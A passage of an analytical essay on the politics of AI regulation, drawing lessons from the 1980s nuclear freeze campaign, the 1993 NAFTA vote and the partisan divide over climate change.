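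Other historians broadly agree. According to an Arms Control Association review, Henry Maar's book on the campaign, *Freeze!*, reaches a similar conclusion, though the reviewer had argued the same thing before and was hardly neutral. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator accepted his general argument but disputed some important points.

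Others argue that Reagan's military build-up pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers, we'd still have the Cold War today". Reagan was also horrified by nuclear war, so he might have sought an agreement without any protests.

Protesters' influence is fairly clear in one episode, but it came mostly from Europeans. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. That evening an American official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, according to the History News Network. Reagan's government meant the offer to weaken the protesters and did not expect Moscow to accept it, but Gorbachev did so six years later.

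There is good evidence that nuclear freeze protests changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that they produced the treaties. The main treaties came in 1987 and 1991, after the campaign had faded and Gorbachev had taken power. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the protests with 20 to 40 per cent of the influence on Reagan's change of direction and 5 to 15 per cent of the influence on the treaties. These numbers are guesses, but the protests do seem to have influenced Reagan's direction more than the treaties. The Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament himself, so its success may also have contributed to its decline.

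#### Nuclear weapons and AI

AI developers helped popularize the nuclear comparison. In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one for American nuclear plants. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* uses the Cold War to argue that rivals can build trust in stages, starting with shared technical standards and outside audits. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

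The nuclear freeze suggests that campaigners against superintelligence could lose public support if their proposals don't bind China. Forsberg's campaign grew quickly after she made the halt mutual, and polls showed that Americans would not have accepted a freeze that preserved a Soviet advantage. Sanders's ban would begin whether or not China agreed to anything. Most Americans want AI to slow down but also want to stay ahead of China, so a bill that took effect only when China signed would probably win more support. It would also do nothing until then, which is a serious drawback if superintelligence is a few years away.

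A mutual halt could be harder to agree on for AI than it was for missiles. In the 1960s the Soviet government rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze because it feared the freeze would keep it in second place. China owns only 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by Bregman's figures, so it has the same reason to refuse. Compliance would also be harder to check. Satellites could be used to count missile silos, and they can be used to find a large data centre, but their images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

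Stopping warhead production would also have saved the government money, and few people outside the arms industry would have missed the warheads, whereas more than a billion people use AI. But the religious right strongly opposed the freeze, and the preacher Jerry Falwell bought advertisements against "freeze-niks" in more than 70 newspapers. By contrast, many conservative Christians now distrust AI.

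### NAFTA, 1993

The North American Free Trade Agreement removed tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. George H. W. Bush's government negotiated it, and Bill Clinton, who had promised to add protections for workers and the environment, took it to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *An Odd Political Alliance Plots a Winning Strategy*, which supported the agreement, described a surprising range of opponents: the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, the right-wing commentator Pat Buchanan, the former California governor Jerry Brown and the Texas billionaire Ross Perot. Most unions and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also opposed it. Nader signed the Pro-Human declaration in 2026.

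Unions feared that factories would move to Mexico, where wages were much lower. Perot, who had won 19 per cent of the vote for president in 1992, predicted a "giant sucking sound" as the jobs left. Nader objected mainly on democratic grounds. In a 1993 text reprinted by the Stanford History Education Group, he argued that the agreement would let big companies get around laws that citizens had won at home. Scruby found in a study of NAFTA's public image that, for many on the right, NAFTA also became a way to express resentment of Mexico.

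The House passed the agreement on 17 November 1993. The party totals come from ProPublica's *House Vote 575*.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 132 | 43 |
| Democrats | 102 | 156 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 234 | 200 |

The independent was Bernie Sanders, then in his second term in the House.

The opponents came fairly close. If 17 supporters had switched sides, the agreement would have failed on a tie. But Clinton lobbied for it, with every living former president on his side, and Republican leaders supplied more than half of the votes. Business also spent heavily. Green Left's *NAFTA* puts the spending by American companies and the Mexican government at $100 million, though the paper was campaigning against the agreement and doesn't show how it got the figure. Eight days before the vote, Perot debated Vice President Al Gore on television and did badly, which helped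 some undecided members vote yes.

The rules of the vote also helped Clinton. Congress had agreed in advance to accept or reject NAFTA without amendments, so opponents had to defeat a president's main foreign economic policy outright. In 2025, by contrast, opponents of the ban on state AI laws could remove it from a much larger bill and let the rest pass.

Some of the partners had also been fighting each other. The Los Angeles Times' *How to Beat the Guys With the Cash* describes how Jim Jontz, an Indiana Democrat, tried to protect old-growth forests. The carpenters' union campaigned against him to protect timber jobs, and he lost his seat in 1992 by about a point. He then returned to Washington to campaign against NAFTA alongside the labour movement that had helped unseat him. Environmentalists and building unions now have the same dispute over data centres.

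The alliance never governed because its members agreed only on opposing NAFTA. Many on the left wanted to raise wages and standards in all three countries, while Buchanan wanted to put America first. An article from the time, reprinted in The Nation's *November 17, 1993*, urged the left to offer an alternative to "the Ross Perots and Pat Buchanans". Perot founded his own party and chose a co-author of his book against NAFTA as his running mate in 1996, but won only 8 per cent of the vote. Buchanan kept running for president, and the unions stayed with the Democrats.

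The opponents of free trade had more success the next time they only had to block a proposal. In 1997 Clinton withdrew a request for the power to negotiate more agreements under the same no-amendment rule, because too few House Democrats would support it. The House voted against granting that power in 1998. Trump later won the presidency while attacking NAFTA, and in 2020 he replaced it with a revised agreement that most members of both parties supported. Sanders voted against it, as he had against NAFTA. The populist right rewrote the agreement only after taking over the Republican Party, and it did not bring Nader or Sanders into government.

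Sanders drew this comparison in his op-ed for Fox News. It suits him because he can say he was right the first time and because many former factory workers now vote Republican. It also fits the present alliance, since Sanders's proposed treaty with China and Bannon's proposed quarantine of China are as hard to combine as the two criticisms of NAFTA were.

Nationalists can oppose AI less easily than they could oppose NAFTA. In 1993 they could oppose the agreement without hesitation because Mexico stood to gain from it. Those who oppose AI have to answer the argument that China will gain if America stops. Another difference is that some AI companies have themselves warned that AI might kill everyone, while the companies that wanted NAFTA gave no such warning about the agreement.

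The Harvard Crimson's *Reading the NAFTA Tea Leaves* (1993) accused NAFTA's opponents, too, of "more than a hint of Ludditism".

### Climate change

NAFTA divided both parties internally, as AI did in 2026. Climate change began in much the same way, but then became one of the most partisan issues in American politics. As late as 1998, a little under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans thought so. In a Pew survey in early 2020, 78 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans thought climate change should be a top priority for the government.

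The politicians divided in several steps:

- 1988: George H. W. Bush, running for president as a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".
- 1992: Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty, which had no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a roll call.
- 1997: The Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones such as China. Later that year Gore helped to negotiate such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol.
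- 2008: John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, still supported a cap on emissions.
- 2009: The House passed a cap by 219–212, with eight Republicans in favour. One of its two authors was Ed Markey. The Senate never voted on it.
- 2010: Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a huge margin.
- 2022: Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without a single Republican vote.

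The coalition for action on climate was broad at first because it asked for little. The 1992 treaty cost voters nothing they would notice, but the Kyoto Protocol and the 2009 bill would have made fossil fuels more expensive. Companies that sold or burned those fuels had been funding a campaign to cast doubt on climate science since 1989. Gore's prominence probably added to the division. His film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, reached a huge audience in 2006, but it also identified the subject with a man Republicans had voted against six years earlier. Voters then divided further as they took cues from their parties.

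The 95–0 vote in 1997 is a good reason not to infer too much from the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws. Senators who wanted a better climate treaty voted with senators who wanted none, and they agreed only until someone proposed a law that would cost money.

Opinion on AI has begun to divide much as opinion on climate change did. In Gallup's climate polls, Democrats became much more worried while Republicans changed only slightly, and the gap took about a decade to open. In YouGov's polls on whether AI might end humanity, liberals have grown much more worried since 2023 and conservatives have hardly changed. The gap on AI could widen quickly if Sanders becomes as closely identified with the issue as Gore became with climate change.

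There are also reasons to expect AI to divide the parties less than climate change did. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and its worst effects seemed far away to most people in the 1990s, but a Republican farmer can see and hear a data centre 300 yards from the farmhouse. This helps the campaign against data centres more than the campaign against superintelligence, because loss of control of AI is as invisible as carbon dioxide was. The AI industry has also given money to both sides, whereas oil and coal companies mostly funded one.

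The people who build AI have also been more open about its dangers than Exxon was about global warming. Exxon's own scientists predicted warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company told the public for years that the science was uncertain. Voters who wanted to believe that the climate was fine could cite the industry. That is harder to do with AI safety, because the heads of three leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

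Finally, Republicans who worried about the climate had no equivalent of Bannon. McCain and Inglis were respected in Washington, but neither had an audience of angry activists who would phone a senator's office for him. Several prominent Republicans have also broken with Trump on AI, and most Republican voters still want regulation.

Bregman uses the climate comparison to shame the left into taking AI seriously. The last excuse on his list of climate deniers' arguments is that the problem is China's fault and "we can't afford to fix it", the same argument that won all 95 votes in the Senate in 1997. On AI, however, that argument comes mostly from the Republicans and investors who want AI built fast, and many of them know how powerful it is.

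A partisan split over AI like the one over climate would probably show up first in Republican primaries. Other Republicans learned from Inglis's defeat that supporting a carbon tax could end their careers, regardless of national polls. If a Republican loses a primary in 2028 for voting to regulate AI, the Republican senators whose votes the Democrats need will draw the same conclusion about AI regulation.
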